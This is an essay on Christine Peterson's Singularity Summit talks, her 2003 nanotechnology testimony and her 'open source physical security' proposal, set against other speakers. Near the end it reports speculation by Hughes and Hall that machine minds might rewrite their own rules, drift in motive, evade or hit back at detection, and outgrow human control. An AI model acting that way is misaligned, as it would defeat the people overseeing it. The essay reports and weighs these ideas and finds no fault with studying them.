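# Christine Peterson's Singularity Summit talks on advanced technology and its risks

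## Peterson's background and her talk at the first Singularity Summit in 2006

Christine Peterson co-founded the Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit that studies the benefits and dangers of future technologies, especially nanotechnology. She spoke at the first two Singularity Summits, public conferences on the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. Her published abstract for the first, held at Stanford University in May 2006, suggests she argued that people could still steer a future shaped by advanced nanotechnology and machine intelligence. At the second, held in San Francisco in September 2007, she proposed "open source physical security," in which citizens would detect dangerous materials with sensors whose design, software and limits the public could inspect.

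Peterson told Wiblin (2017), in *Christine Peterson on the ’80s futurist movement and its lessons*, that her first cause, before nanotechnology, was space settlement, which her circle hoped would take some of the burden of human civilization off the Earth. Space settlement had immense up-front costs, while nanotechnology rested on chemistry, a far cheaper science, and many space activists moved over to it. K. Eric Drexler, whom Peterson knew when both were undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the movement's founding book, *Engines of Creation* (1986). She worked an ordinary paying job for about five years to help make sure it was published. Foresight also began in 1986.

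The institute also wrote free software, a tool for annotating web pages, which put Peterson in touch with the people who were about to release the code of the Netscape browser in 1998. Because newcomers took "free software" to mean software that cost nothing, she suggested "open source software" instead, and the term caught on. It refers to a way of developing software in which anyone may read, check and improve the code.

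### The Singularity, advanced nanotechnology and Joy's essay

The Singularity is a predicted period in which intelligence greater than human makes the future very hard to foresee. The best-known early statement of the idea is a 1993 paper by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge (2007) later wrote in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* that people might soon create, or become, creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension, and that the result would be as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". The inventor Ray Kurzweil put more emphasis on speed. In the press release for the first summit, which Yudkowsky (2006) circulated on a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Kurzweil predicted that computers would pass for human in conversation by 2029 and that civilization would be billions of times more intelligent by the 2040s.

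Advanced nanotechnology is the predicted ability to build devices and systems with atomic precision. Peterson explained it to the US Congress in April 2003, at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). She said that chemists already had atomic precision in single molecules and engineers could already make large, complex structures, but nobody could do both at once. The goal was to combine the two using something like nanometre-scale factories, with conveyor belts and robotic arms that bring molecular parts together and bond them in designed positions. She distinguished this from the nanomaterials already on sale, such as the fine ceramic particles in sunscreen, and expected those materials to have modest social effects by comparison.

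People had argued publicly about how to handle such a technology since April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology differ from earlier dangerous technologies because their products might copy themselves, and because a small group with the right knowledge could do damage that once took the resources of a state. He called for relinquishment, which meant giving up the development of technologies judged too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind them. Kurzweil (2006), in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, instead favoured continuing development under rules and with defences, as Peterson had in her testimony.

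### What she told Congress in 2003

She expected large benefits. Molecular machines could repair tissue whatever the cause of a disease, factories could run without chemical pollution, and cheap production from common materials could raise living standards. Strong, light materials would lower the cost of reaching space. She told the committee that the environmental uses were the ones that excited her.

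She then listed four kinds of trouble, each with a remedy.

| Danger | Her proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Accidents, including machines that copy themselves too often | Safety rules, already in draft at Foresight, with cooperation from industry |
| Economic disruption | Education and training, for a more flexible workforce |
| Lack of access, if patents tie up basic molecular parts | Fewer patents on such parts; "open source"-style terms for publicly funded research |
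| Deliberate abuse and terrorism | An open international research program among democracies, with a parallel arms control effort |

Peterson considered deliberate abuse the most serious of these and the hardest to deal with. She had in mind the very rapid manufacture of conventional weapons, new weapons resembling "smart" chemical ones, and totalitarian control of populations through nanoscale sensors. Kurzweil, who testified at the same hearing, showed why safety rules that restrain careful builders would do little to stop someone determined to break them. Under one design that Foresight favoured, a machine could copy itself only after receiving an encrypted code that it could not pass on to its copies. An opponent could get around this by giving the machine enough memory to store the code and pass it on.

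Peterson rejected bans and moratoria as infeasible. She argued that spending on nanotechnology was already international and that countries were racing for economic and military advantage, so law-abiding countries that held back would hand the lead to others. This is a fair argument against a pause by one country or a few, but a weaker one against an agreement among all the main developers. Peterson herself wanted arms control with verification, which assumes that inspectors can find out what laboratories are doing.

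She also argued that delay could make the world less safe. A project aimed at molecular manufacturing in 2003 would have had to be large, and therefore easy to watch. As tools improved everywhere, smaller groups in places that are hard to monitor would be able to do the same work. The safest course might then be a fast, well-funded project carried out openly. By the estimates she cited, such a project could succeed in ten to fifteen years. The weakness of this plan is that success would also show everyone else that the goal is within reach.

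All of this assumed that molecular manufacturing was possible, and Peterson called its arrival inexorable. The chemist Vicki Colvin of Rice University said that most academic researchers saw substantial problems with self-replicating machines, and that money for research on social effects should go first to the particles that people were already putting on their skin. Peterson agreed that this research needed more funding, but said that in over twenty years she had met no substantive technical argument against molecular manufacturing. The lack of a refutation does not show that anyone can build it. Still, her one request to Congress was for a review in which proponents and critics would put their cases to unbiased physicists. In 2017 she told Wiblin that she thought artificial intelligence would probably arrive before molecular manufacturing.

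Langdon Winner, a political theorist, raised a different objection. He preferred technologies whose effects people can reverse, and wanted panels of ordinary citizens, selected much like juries, to examine nanotechnology early. When a congressman asked how to make an advisory committee matter, Peterson talked about clear engineering goals, while Winner warned against leaving the questions to scientific and engineering elites. Citizens have very little part in Peterson's testimony, though they have the leading part in her 2007 proposal.

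### The first summit

The first Singularity Summit was held on Saturday 13 May 2006 in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium, with free admission. Accounts of who organized it differ. The press release names Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program as the host and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence as one of six co-sponsors. When a blogger described the Singularity Institute as the driving force, its executive director, Tyler Emerson, replied that this was partly accurate but that the event was Stanford's. His correction appears in Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*. The Singularity Institute has since become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's archive of the series, *Singularity Summit*, credits the institute, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel with founding the conference. These accounts could both be true if Stanford hosted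 a first meeting that the institute had done much to bring about, and the institute then continued it as an annual series.

The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes Peterson in its talk lists for 2006 and 2007 but not for 2008 to 2011. However, the Foresight Institute's events calendar announced her for a panel at a workshop attached to the 2008 summit and for a panel on advances in artificial intelligence and their dangers at the 2012 summit.

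### The argument of the 2006 talk

Her talk was titled "Bringing Humanity and the Biosphere through the Singularity", and the question assigned to her in the press release was how to do so safely. She published the abstract herself, in a notice on Foresight's site headed *Reserve now for Summit with Drexler, Kurzweil, Hofstadter, Thiel, Jurvetson, etc*. The abstract presents a four-step argument in three sentences.

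The talk starts with the scale of the change Peterson expected, both in the physical world, through advanced nanotechnology, and in "the world of the mind", through machine intelligence. Her 2003 testimony had dealt only with nanotechnology. Adding machine intelligence matters because a plan for governing one technology may fail if the other arrives first and changes who, or what, governs.

Peterson then claims in the abstract that "we need not abandon efforts to steer this future". The goal is a future that works for both humans and the biosphere, so human survival on a ruined planet would not count as success. This fits the motive given in her Foresight Institute biography, which is to help the environment and traditional human communities avoid harm. But the abstract gives no criteria for whether a future "works", so people who agree on the phrase could disagree about almost any actual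 outcome, including one in which humans change themselves a great deal.

The third step is that people can identify some "ground conditions needed for success" now. These conditions are necessary, but "some" implies that the list is incomplete, so meeting every condition on it would not guarantee success.

The abstract does not name the conditions, and they remain unknown. MIRI lists an audio recording of the talk but no transcript, and no slides or live notes of it have come to light. *Is the singularity near?* (2006), an attendee's account, notes that audio of every presentation and slides for most of them had gone online, but it does not describe what Peterson said. Neither does Dick Lepre's account of the day for Daily Kos. Nothing links the remedies of 2003 to the talk, though they might look like candidates for the conditions.

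Finally, the abstract mentions "some reasons to hope that success is not implausible", but it doesn't name these either. The wording is cautious, since something "not implausible" can still be unlikely. By contrast, a listener's account, *Christine Peterson Talks Nanotech* (2005), describes her introductory talk to Stanford business students six months earlier as an optimistic vision.

### From a plausible success to a reason for steering

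Read strictly, the abstract concludes only that people need not give up. The last step is enough to support that, because failure is not certain if success is a real possibility. Most readers will take Peterson to mean something stronger, that people should try to steer, and this does not follow from plausibility alone. It depends on how much difference steering makes compared with the effort it takes. If a good outcome has a 60 percent chance whatever anyone does, success is quite plausible but effort is wasted. If effort raises the chance from 1 percent to 3 percent, success is still improbable, but with stakes this large the effort could be well worth making.

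The ground conditions can supply the missing link. Call success S and one of the conditions G. Since S cannot happen without G,

P(S) = P(G) × P(S given G).

If effort makes G more likely, it also makes success more likely, in proportion to P(S given G). P(S given G) is at least as large as P(S), so it cannot be close to zero if success is not implausible to begin with. For example, if P(S given G) is 20 percent, raising the chance of G from 50 to 60 percent raises the chance of success from 10 to 12 percent. The abstract's two final claims therefore together support a stronger conclusion than either does alone.

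The two remaining assumptions are that people can affect whether G holds, which is hard to judge while nobody knows what G is, and that their efforts won't damage the other things success depends on. In an example from the testimony, not the talk, a fast and open research project might keep the work where democracies can watch it but also let a hostile group copy the results sooner.

In April 2006, Kip Werking raised both doubts with Emerson in the comments on the Fight Aging! post about the coming summit. He argued that one person's contribution, like one vote in a presidential election, was too small to be worth making, and that nobody could tell whether it was better to hasten or postpone the Singularity. The comparison with voting is weak because very few people were working on the problem, and so much was at stake that even a small change in probability could be valuable. The second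 doubt is harder to answer, because an effort that pushes in the wrong direction does harm. Emerson replied that the institute first wanted to find out whether safe machine intelligence was feasible, which makes research the first step in influencing the outcome.

Under Vinge's definition, what lies beyond the Singularity is unimaginable. This makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition, as Vinge acknowledged, and it is unclear how anyone could list in 2006 what success would require. The best defence of Peterson is that the conditions for success might concern the period leading up to the Singularity, when humans are still making the decisions. Some conditions could then be known in advance, but they would not cover what happens afterwards.

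When Wiblin asked in 2017 whether Foresight's early work on nanotechnology had been premature, Peterson replied that nobody would ever know, because it was a one-off effort with no possible control.

The abstract also leaves open who should do the steering. Three days before the summit, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard complained that no speaker would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) thought that such regulation needed a broad public movement behind it and that treaties could cover intelligent weapons. Peterson's "we" is equally compatible with that program, with voluntary guidelines among companies, and with work that citizens take on themselves, the approach she chose for her talk the following year.

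## The 2007 talk on open source physical security

Peterson gave her second summit talk, "Preparing for Bizarreness: Open Source Physical Security", on 9 September 2007 at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. The talk was about detecting weapons, an unusual subject for a program mostly about artificial intelligence. Software may have been the link. In her announcement of the summit, Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology and the wildcard of advanced software* (2007), she wrote that programs able to model how molecules interact would greatly speed up nanotechnology, which she expected to produce new weapons.

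MIRI lists a recording and a transcript of the talk. Ten months later, on 23 July 2008, Peterson gave a version of the argument as a keynote at the O'Reilly Open Source Convention in Portland, Oregon. Her 29 slides, *Open Source Physical Security*, survive in a repost. *There and back again* (2008), an attendee's article in Free Software Magazine, records the same title and some of the same material. The slides cannot be the 2007 ones unchanged, because one mentions a ricin case from 2008.

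Another speaker's talk gives one glimpse of the original. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, the sociologist James Hughes (2007) credited Peterson with warning against "a top-down solution that comes up with something we don't like". (He dated his talk to 8 September, but mentioned what he had heard "this weekend", which fits the 9th better.) So she did criticize top-down security at the summit. The details below come from 2008 and later, and she may have put them differently in 2007.

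The idea was probably older than the summit. In *Open source security for nanotechnology*, Peterson described it as "open-source style security principles extended to physical space" and asked how anyone might do this. She wrote the description for a panel with the security expert Bruce Schneier at Penguicon, a software and science fiction convention. Penguicon's *Penguicast Episode 0007* (2007), released that July, names her as that year's science guest of honor, which suggests that the panel took place before the summit. She also led a session on the subject at the Foresight Institute's Vision Weekend (2007).

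### From cheaper weapons to chemical surveillance

On her second slide in 2008, Peterson asked the audience to check her logic. It starts with a graph of two lines, on which the cost of weapons of mass destruction falls as technology advances and income per person rises. She put no figures on either line, but the effect compounds quickly. If the cost of a weapon fell by 10 percent a year and incomes grew by 2 percent, then after twenty years the weapon would cost about a twelfth as much relative to income. A small group might then be able to afford what once took the budget of a state.

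Peterson described explosives, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons as present-day weapons. She said biological weapons were at an early stage and called them nasty but delicate and hard to control. She expected nanoweapons to come later and to be like biological weapons, but tougher and easier to control.

Besides money, an attacker needs skill, materials and the ability to work unnoticed. By Peterson's own account, the difficulty of controlling biological weapons had also limited them. Her argument holds only if technology lowers these barriers too. She gave some reason to think it might in a 2010 talk with nearly the same slides, when she mentioned a man caught in a Las Vegas hotel with ricin, a poison that can be made from castor beans. She said he was neither a terrorist nor a genius.

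Peterson then argued that frightened governments with poor data make mistakes. Her example was the August 1998 American cruise missile attack on a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, which the Clinton administration suspected of involvement in chemical weapons. The American case relied heavily on a soil sample that officials said contained a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Outsiders could not check the sample.

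One listener, in *Making History* (2008), took the example as a case of too little surveillance leading to bad data and bad decisions. That seems right, and it means Peterson was not against sensing as such. She gave the talk again in October 2008, and Future Salon's notice for it, *Open Source Sensing* (2008), promised a way to both reduce surveillance and "head off Iraq-style wars". A country under false suspicion would benefit from being able to show that it had nothing to hide.

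The Sudan example is a good argument for data that both sides can check, but a weaker one for putting citizens in charge of collecting it. International inspectors might have tested the plant just as well, and the US government probably wouldn't have trusted readings from sensors in Sudanese hands. A clean reading also rules out only the substances the sensor can detect, and only at its location.

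Fear also leads to more surveillance. According to Route Fifty's *Privacy and sensor networks*, Peterson told the 2008 audience that people in Washington "don't have a big tool set" for terrorism, so they turn to surveillance of every kind. Her slides listed electronic, video, biological and chemical surveillance, and she said the government was integrating them into a national system.

Nanotechnology makes chemical surveillance cheap. Peterson expected it to progress from materials to devices and then to whole systems, and sensors able to detect a single molecule were already arriving. One detector she described produced a continuous "spectrum" of information about any nearby chemical agents, and its users could easily reprogram it. Researchers had also begun to test sewage for traces of illegal drugs. A test at a treatment plant covers a whole town, but the same test further up the pipe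 would cover a street or a single building.

Peterson joked about someone finding one drug molecule in a meeting hall and ordering everybody out for a breath check. The serious point is that as detectors become more sensitive, a positive reading is weaker evidence about any particular person, because clothes and money carry tiny traces around.

### Top-down and bottom-up security

Peterson described the official response as a top-down approach to a bottom-up problem, because small, scattered groups would create the danger and a large central bureaucracy was badly placed to deal with them. Her lists of what each kind of security involves match up roughly as follows.

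| Top-down security | Bottom-up security |
|---|---|
| Centralized | Decentralized |
| Mandatory | Voluntary or privatized |
| Monolithic | Experimental |
| Limited in participation | Collaborative |
| Secretive | Open and transparent |
| | Minimal |

She thought the first approach led toward a surveillance state. Her motto for the second was "Track the problem, not the people."

"Minimal", the only item without a counterpart, probably protects privacy the most, because a decentralized, voluntary and open network could still record everything it picked up. The qualities in each column also don't have to go together. A government could publish the code of a centralized network, and a landlord could run a small private one in secret. Peterson's objections to secrecy are strong, but they don't apply to a central network that outsiders can inspect.

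### The comparison with voting machines

Peterson opened the keynote with electronic voting, according to *OSCON Keynotes and USV Portfolio* (Continuations, 2008). American states had bought voting machines that ran on secret software, so voters had to trust the count. She thought the open source community could have prevented this by speaking up earlier. She saw sensor software as being where voting software had been a few years before, and offered the slogan "No secret software for public sensing data!"

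The comparison was topical because California had commissioned a review of electronic voting machines from three manufacturers in the months before the summit. Schneier (2007) reported in *Assurance* that experts who attacked the machines and read their source code found serious flaws in all of them. This is good evidence that outside scrutiny catches what manufacturers miss. However, the state had appointed these experts, so inspection by a trusted few may achieve much of what Peterson wanted from full publication. In 2010 she accepted something close to this, saying that voting software did not have to be open source as such, as long as its makers disclosed the code.

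*Making History*, written by a listener, objected that the slogan conflated software with data. Peterson's 2010 talk answers this objection fairly well. She asked what must be open, what can be, and what must not be. In an election, the hardware and software must be open, but John Smith's vote for the Democrats must not be. She also wanted sensors to be open, but data about people's medical conditions or drug use to be protected.

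A bigger difference is that elections and weapons detection have different adversaries. The main worry about a voting machine is that the people who build or run it will cheat or make mistakes, and publishing the code guards against both. The operators of a sensor network might do the same, but the network also has to detect people who are trying to evade it, and they can read the published code too.

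### The design and the anthrax example

Peterson wanted citizens to control the sensors and to develop them like open source software. The sensors would detect "materials of concern" but not track individuals. They would be "verifiably limited", meaning the public could confirm what the sensors were unable to do.

She wanted the sensors to ignore drugs altogether, partly for a practical reason. In 2010 she thought people would accept sensors only if they knew the devices were not looking for drugs. A network that ignored a common and mostly private offence would have more volunteers and so find more weapons.

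Under the more exact rule in the Future Salon notice, communities should gather and share the minimum information needed to satisfy their neighbors' reasonable concerns about specific weapons "able to affect those neighbors directly". Who is entitled to know about a weapon therefore depends on its reach. Peterson wrote that a "community" could range from a household to a nation, depending on whether the danger was TNT or a nuclear bomb.

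Her example was a mutual exchange of data about anthrax within 100 km. She gave it only a line, but it might work like this. Two towns 60 km apart each run their own sensors. They agree in advance on which readings count as anthrax, how soon to share them, what to include and how long to keep the data. If a sensor in the first town finds spores, the second town learns the substance, the time and the rough location, and can warn its hospitals. It learns no names and nothing about drugs. A later warning might go the other way, so both towns have a reason to keep to the agreement.

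A circle with a radius of 100 km covers about 31,000 square kilometres, so a town could have many partners. Fifty communities all within range of one another would need 1,225 separate agreements if each pair negotiated its own. They would almost certainly adopt a common standard instead, and somebody would have to maintain it, which would bring back a little of the centralization Peterson wanted to avoid. A town might also hide an embarrassing reading. Open designs would let its neighbors examine its sensors but would not force it to report what the sensors detected.

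False alarms are a more basic difficulty. As an illustration, with numbers that are not Peterson's, take a network of 10,000 sensors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm on any given day. The expected number of false alarms is

10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 a day.

If a real release happened once in ten years, there would be about 3,650 false alarms for every real one, and people would soon stop responding.

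The usual remedy is to require confirmation. Suppose the operators put the sensors in pairs and respond only when both sensors in a pair go off on the same day. If errors are independent, the 5,000 pairs would produce 5,000 × (1/10,000)², or 0.00005, false alarms a day, which is one in about 55 years. But the network would also miss more real releases. If each sensor detects nine in ten, and the misses are independent too, a pair detects only about eight in ten. The errors may well not be independent, since a harmless relative of anthrax or a bug in shared software could set off both sensors.

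Peterson's list of real attacks and plots shows how easily this can happen. Alongside the American anthrax letters of 2001 and the Tokyo sarin attack of 1995, she listed "Ricin (London 2002)", apparently meaning the plot in which a preliminary test found ricin in a London flat but the government's laboratory later found none.

### Objections to the design

The most obvious objection is that openness helps attackers. A commenter on destinyland's 2009 post *Sensing Technology As Open Source's New Frontier*, on the technology site Slashdot, raised this objection but added that the "smart good guys" can read the source too, which should leave fewer holes to exploit. Peterson similarly expected that in the long term only open source defences would keep up with rapidly advancing weapons, just as open source software was faster at dealing with computer viruses.

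Publishing a sensor's design helps with accidental flaws, which somebody can repair once they are public, but not with deliberate limits on what the sensor detects. If citizens can verify that a sensor ignores a certain substance, an attacker can verify it too and choose that substance. Cryptographers publish their methods and keep only a key secret. In a sensor network, the nearest thing to a key is probably the position of the sensors and the timing of checks. Communities could keep those private while publishing the design, though an attacker would still know which substances the sensors ignore. Peterson's distinction between what must and must not be open leaves room for this kind of secrecy, although she applied it to personal data and not to sensor placement.

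It is also hard to see how anyone could verify the limits of a programmable sensor. Peterson welcomed programmability, and in 2010 she called it great for people who build their own devices. But if a software update can turn an anthrax detector into a drug detector, you can't learn much about what the device will do later by reading its current code. You would also need proof that a deployed device runs the published code. The detector that records a continuous spectrum is even harder to limit, because its raw readings contain data about drugs even when its software reports only weapons.

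Peterson repeated in 2010 that sensors must be verifiably limited, but did not explain how. One way would be to build the limit into the chemistry, with a surface that binds only to anthrax. That is much easier to check than software, but the owners would have to replace the hardware whenever a new weapon appeared, so the defence would struggle to keep pace in the way she hoped. Another possibility is a programmable device that accepts only updates that several independent groups have approved and published. This preserves some flexibility, but requires trusting those groups and the mechanism that blocks other updates.

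Someone also has to respond to an alarm. In her slides, Peterson left it to communities to agree on how to treat the data. By 2010 she was saying that communities had to take responsibility for "the whole issue", and that asking the federal government to solve it would be like asking it to solve computer viruses. She was glad that the FBI knew about the risks of synthetic biology, but she did not expect it to fix them.

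The comparison with computer viruses is least convincing here. The owner of an infected computer can wipe it, but an anthrax alarm may require someone to evacuate a building, hand out antibiotics or search a locked room. In most places only officials can legally enter without consent, so a voluntary network would end up passing its alarms to the police, and the agreements between communities would need to cover how the police may use them. Peterson does not seem to have addressed this.

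Voluntary participation raises a related problem because people building a weapon will not agree to host a sensor. The network can find them only if something escapes from their premises and reaches a neighbor's sensor. Airborne spores and some kinds of radiation might do so, but a well-sealed container may give off nothing until someone opens it.

Finally, code review may not carry over to physical devices. Another Slashdot reader pointed out that open source software depends on volunteers whose work costs next to nothing to copy, whereas somebody has to make, pay for and ship every sensor. Others replied that only the design needs to be open, and that combining readings from many sensors into a useful picture is mostly a software problem. These replies are reasonable for development but less so for verification. Anyone can check that two copies of a program are identical, but two sensors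 built from the same plans can differ because of a bad part, poor calibration or accumulated dust.

Peterson asked for the hardware to be open as well as the software, which lets outsiders look for mistakes in the plans. But to find out whether a particular sensor works, someone has to expose it to a known sample and check its reading. California's reviewers similarly attacked the voting machines as well as reading the code. A citizen network could test randomly chosen sensors with harmless substitutes for the real agents, but it would have to keep doing so for as long as the sensors were in use.

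## How the talks were received and how they compared with those of other speakers

Peterson's name helped to draw an audience to the first summit. Before the event, the blogger nemorathwald (2006), in *The Singularity Summit*, counted her among eight familiar speakers who made up "the most exciting lineup of Guests of Honor ever". People who wrote about the two events afterwards mostly discussed other speakers.

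### The audience at Stanford in 2006

Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* quotes a publicist who counted more than 1,800 filled seats and another 1,000 people on the waiting list. The journalist Tom Abate (2007), in *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, gave a figure of 1,300. Admission was free, so the publicist may have been counting reservations, including some from people who never came.

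The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which studied the effects of molecular manufacturing, posted live notes. In its summary, also quoted by Fight Aging!, the center wrote that even in Silicon Valley "the largest applause was reserved for those with the most reactionary views". Dick Lepre, in his Daily Kos account, was likewise "stunned" by how reactionary many of the speakers and listeners were. Lepre was enthusiastic about the technology and seems to have used the word for people who mainly talked about its dangers. The center doesn't name any speakers in its remark about the applause. The audience might have liked Peterson's talk about bringing humanity and the biosphere through safely, or might have found her too willing to accept the technology.

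*Is the singularity near?*, an attendee's account, singles out three talks as valuable: those of Kurzweil, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and Sebastian Thrun, who ran Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory and described the driverless car with which his team had won a desert race. Lepre also chose Kurzweil and Thrun, along with Drexler and the futurist John Smart, and liked Thrun partly because "he had actually done something". Lepre thought Smart was the only speaker with a comprehensive idea of both the good and the bad. This implies that Peterson's talk impressed Lepre less, and it is the closest thing to a verdict on her talk. But Lepre left out nine of the thirteen speakers named in the press release, including Hofstadter.

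Another blogger, LaBlogga (2006), in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, complained that the speakers had developed their ideas separately and did not even share a vocabulary. LaBlogga thought the movement needed an outreach and policy organization, perhaps like the Foresight Institute. In this suggestion, LaBlogga complimented Peterson's organization but did not address her talk.

### The summit in San Francisco in 2007

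The second summit cost $50 for two days, in a theatre that had 962 seats according to Emerson. Ronald Bailey put the attendance at about 600 in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007), a long report for *Reason* magazine. Stephen Omohundro, who spoke at the summit, put it at about 1,000, including more than 40 media outlets, in *The Singularity Summit 2007* (2007). Both could be roughly right if Bailey estimated the number of people in the room at one time and Omohundro counted everyone who came over the weekend. Even Omohundro's figure is below the lowest one for 2006.

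Bailey did not mention Peterson, but he also left out seven of the other sixteen speakers in Foresight Institute's announcement, including Thiel, the host, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who gave the opening talk. He wrote about how superintelligent machines would treat people, and Peterson's talk about weapon sensors had little bearing on that. His omission is therefore no evidence that the audience disliked her talk.

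Bailey's article did affect what outsiders thought the summit was about. Stephen Luttrell, who followed the event from a distance, found it very odd that the article mentioned nanotechnology only once (*Singularity Summit 2007*, 2007). He was mainly interested in using nanotechnology to build computers, but readers of the article would not even have known that a nanotechnology specialist had spoken. Luttrell also read live notes by the blogger David Orban and was disappointed by "so many apparently superficial opinions", though he was judging the whole event from hurried notes.

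Live notes are the most likely place to find a reaction to Peterson's talk, which she gave on the second day. Luttrell linked to an entry by Orban about that afternoon, and Orban (2007), in *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007*, recommended posts by Dan Farber of the technology site ZDNet, but neither the entry nor the posts have been found. Anne Corwin (2007), in *More on the Singularity Summit 2007*, wrote about three of the first day's speakers. By November, the Information Processing blogger had enjoyed the recordings of Omohundro, Thiel and the investor Steve Jurvetson, but had not yet had time for quite a few of the others.

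The recordings included a panel discussion with Peterson, Hughes and Yudkowsky. The running order in Galili (2007) puts it after their individual talks, with Peterson speaking after Jurvetson and before the other two panelists. What the panelists said to each other is unknown, which is a pity because they had three quite different plans for dealing with dangerous technology.

Hughes, who spoke directly after Peterson, gave a small hint of the audience's mood. He said that his background was in politics and public policy, and added, "Apparently some of you hate that, I've just heard." He may have been referring to her talk or to a question about it. If so, some listeners shared her distrust of government, or perhaps disliked political subjects altogether.

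Peterson may have done more for the summits by introducing Thiel to Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, than by giving either talk. Emerson told Abate that Peterson had invited Thiel to a dinner with Yudkowsky. The two men got on well, and Thiel later backed the institute and then the 2007 summit.

In Tomorrow Makers' *A Singularity in Our Future*, written in October 2012 about the previous weekend, Gail Taylor recalled Peterson reminding everyone that people with money and power in governments and corporations were already exploring the Singularity. This was a later summit than the 2007 one, as Taylor also met students from Singularity University, which did not exist in 2007. Taylor then urged ordinary citizens to inform themselves and take part, which sounds like Peterson but may have been Taylor's own conclusion.

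### Open machines and open defences

Like Peterson, the futurist Jamais Cascio recommended openness in his 2007 talk. He argued for open sourcing the development of greater-than-human AI, according to *Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity* (2007), from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which Hughes directed. In the text of his talk, published by IEET, Cascio started from video games, camera phones and Google Earth, because he thought even small choices about everyday technology could have profound consequences. He imagined devices that record a person's whole life but leave out copyrighted music, and displays that make a sponsor's products stand out while hiding those of competitors. These examples suggest that he wanted openness so outsiders could read the code and find out whose interests its makers had built into it.

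His version of openness attracted some outside attention. *We Need an Open Singularity, Noted Futurist Declaims* (2007), a blog post, responded favorably to the talk but said the term "artificial intelligence" should be abandoned, as phlogiston was, the imaginary substance early chemists used to explain fire.

J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, also wanted AI to be open source. He spoke on the morning of the same day as Peterson, according to Singularity News' *Revising Asimov's Three Laws* (2007). Bailey reported his argument in some detail. Hall thought fixed moral rules would fail because they could not cover new situations and a clever machine could rewrite them, so builders should try to give machines something like a conscience. Borrowing a comparison from the economist Robin Hanson, he said corporations are already superhuman psychopaths, yet people survive alongside them,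 partly because outside auditors check their books. Likewise, he argued, people would have better reason to trust an AI whose code others had inspected.

Peterson's title and later slides are about opening up the defences instead. The surviving material from her talk does not show whether she agreed with Cascio and Hall about AI.

All three distrusted power that outsiders cannot inspect, but publishing the complete code of a dangerous AI is much riskier than publishing the design of an anthrax sensor. Someone who reads the sensor's design may learn how to avoid it but still has to obtain anthrax, while someone who copies the AI's code needs only enough computers to run it. One can therefore consistently want open sensors and closed AI. Hall's comparison with auditing also supports less than he wanted, since a company can show an auditor its books without making its trade secrets public.

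According to Information Processing's summary of his talk, Jurvetson expected people to create AI through evolutionary algorithms and to understand how they had made it but not how it worked. If he was right, a further difficulty is that reading a machine's source code would reveal little about how it would behave. A sensor is much simpler, and its owner can test it against a known sample.

Like Peterson, Hibbard favored openness. In a paper for a workshop on AI, he argued that open source design would encourage cooperation and reassure the public that they, and experts they trusted, had a part in the decisions. But while Peterson preferred voluntary, decentralized action, Hibbard also wanted changes in the law to make AI's designers and managers responsible for general human welfare.

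### Hughes on guarding against machine minds

Hughes came closest to Peterson's subject, because he also wanted a network of detectors, in his case for "self-willed" machine intelligence, which he thought might evolve on the internet without anyone designing it. As a warning, he described the Storm worm, malicious software that he said had taken over as many as two million computers. When researchers scanned it, the infected machines flooded the researchers' connections with traffic.

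In the abstract and text of his talk, Hughes proposed several layers of protection:

- Governments and security firms would develop detectors and countermeasures, building on the networks that already dealt with computer viruses.
- Countries would extend international controls on dangerous software. His precedent was the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which about 40 countries restricted exports of items such as supercomputers and cryptographic software.
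- People would enhance their own intelligence in order to keep up with the machines.
- Minds with capacities as dangerous as a car would need a license, and perhaps only governments would own those as dangerous as a nuclear weapon. Some technologies might need a ban.

In this part of the talk, Hughes borrowed Peterson's warning about top-down solutions but drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. Peterson wanted citizens to build an alternative to official security, while Hughes wanted futurists to join the official debate early enough to influence the result. Peterson cited computer viruses as a reason not to rely on the federal government, but Hughes thought they had led governments and companies to create the kind of international network he wanted to extend.

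Hughes has the better case on machine minds. A program can cross a border in seconds and gives off nothing a chemical sensor could detect, so Peterson's design does not cover the danger most of the audience had come to hear about. But his own detectors would face an opponent that, unlike anthrax, might hide or hit back, as the Storm worm did. He admitted that an international police force might need its own AI, and he doubted that humans could control an AI powerful enough for the job, comparing them to a soldier trying to control an elephant on a battlefield.

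Bailey objected to government ownership for reasons Peterson might have shared. He thought governments could themselves be superhuman psychopaths, and that nobody could permanently stop others from building AI in secret.

### Building a safe AI first, or stopping

Bailey hoped that the Singularity Institute would create a friendly AI before anybody built a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's second talk of the weekend was called "The Challenge of Friendly AI", and part of the challenge was deciding which values to build in. He asked the audience to imagine an AI with the values of the ancient Greeks. In Bailey's account, such an AI would have vetoed a civilization that outlawed slavery and gave women rights.

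Hughes called friendly AI a good project but doubted that it would be enough, because a machine's motives might drift or the machine might edit them. He also thought it was magical thinking to expect "three guys in their shorts" in a laboratory to solve the world's problems.

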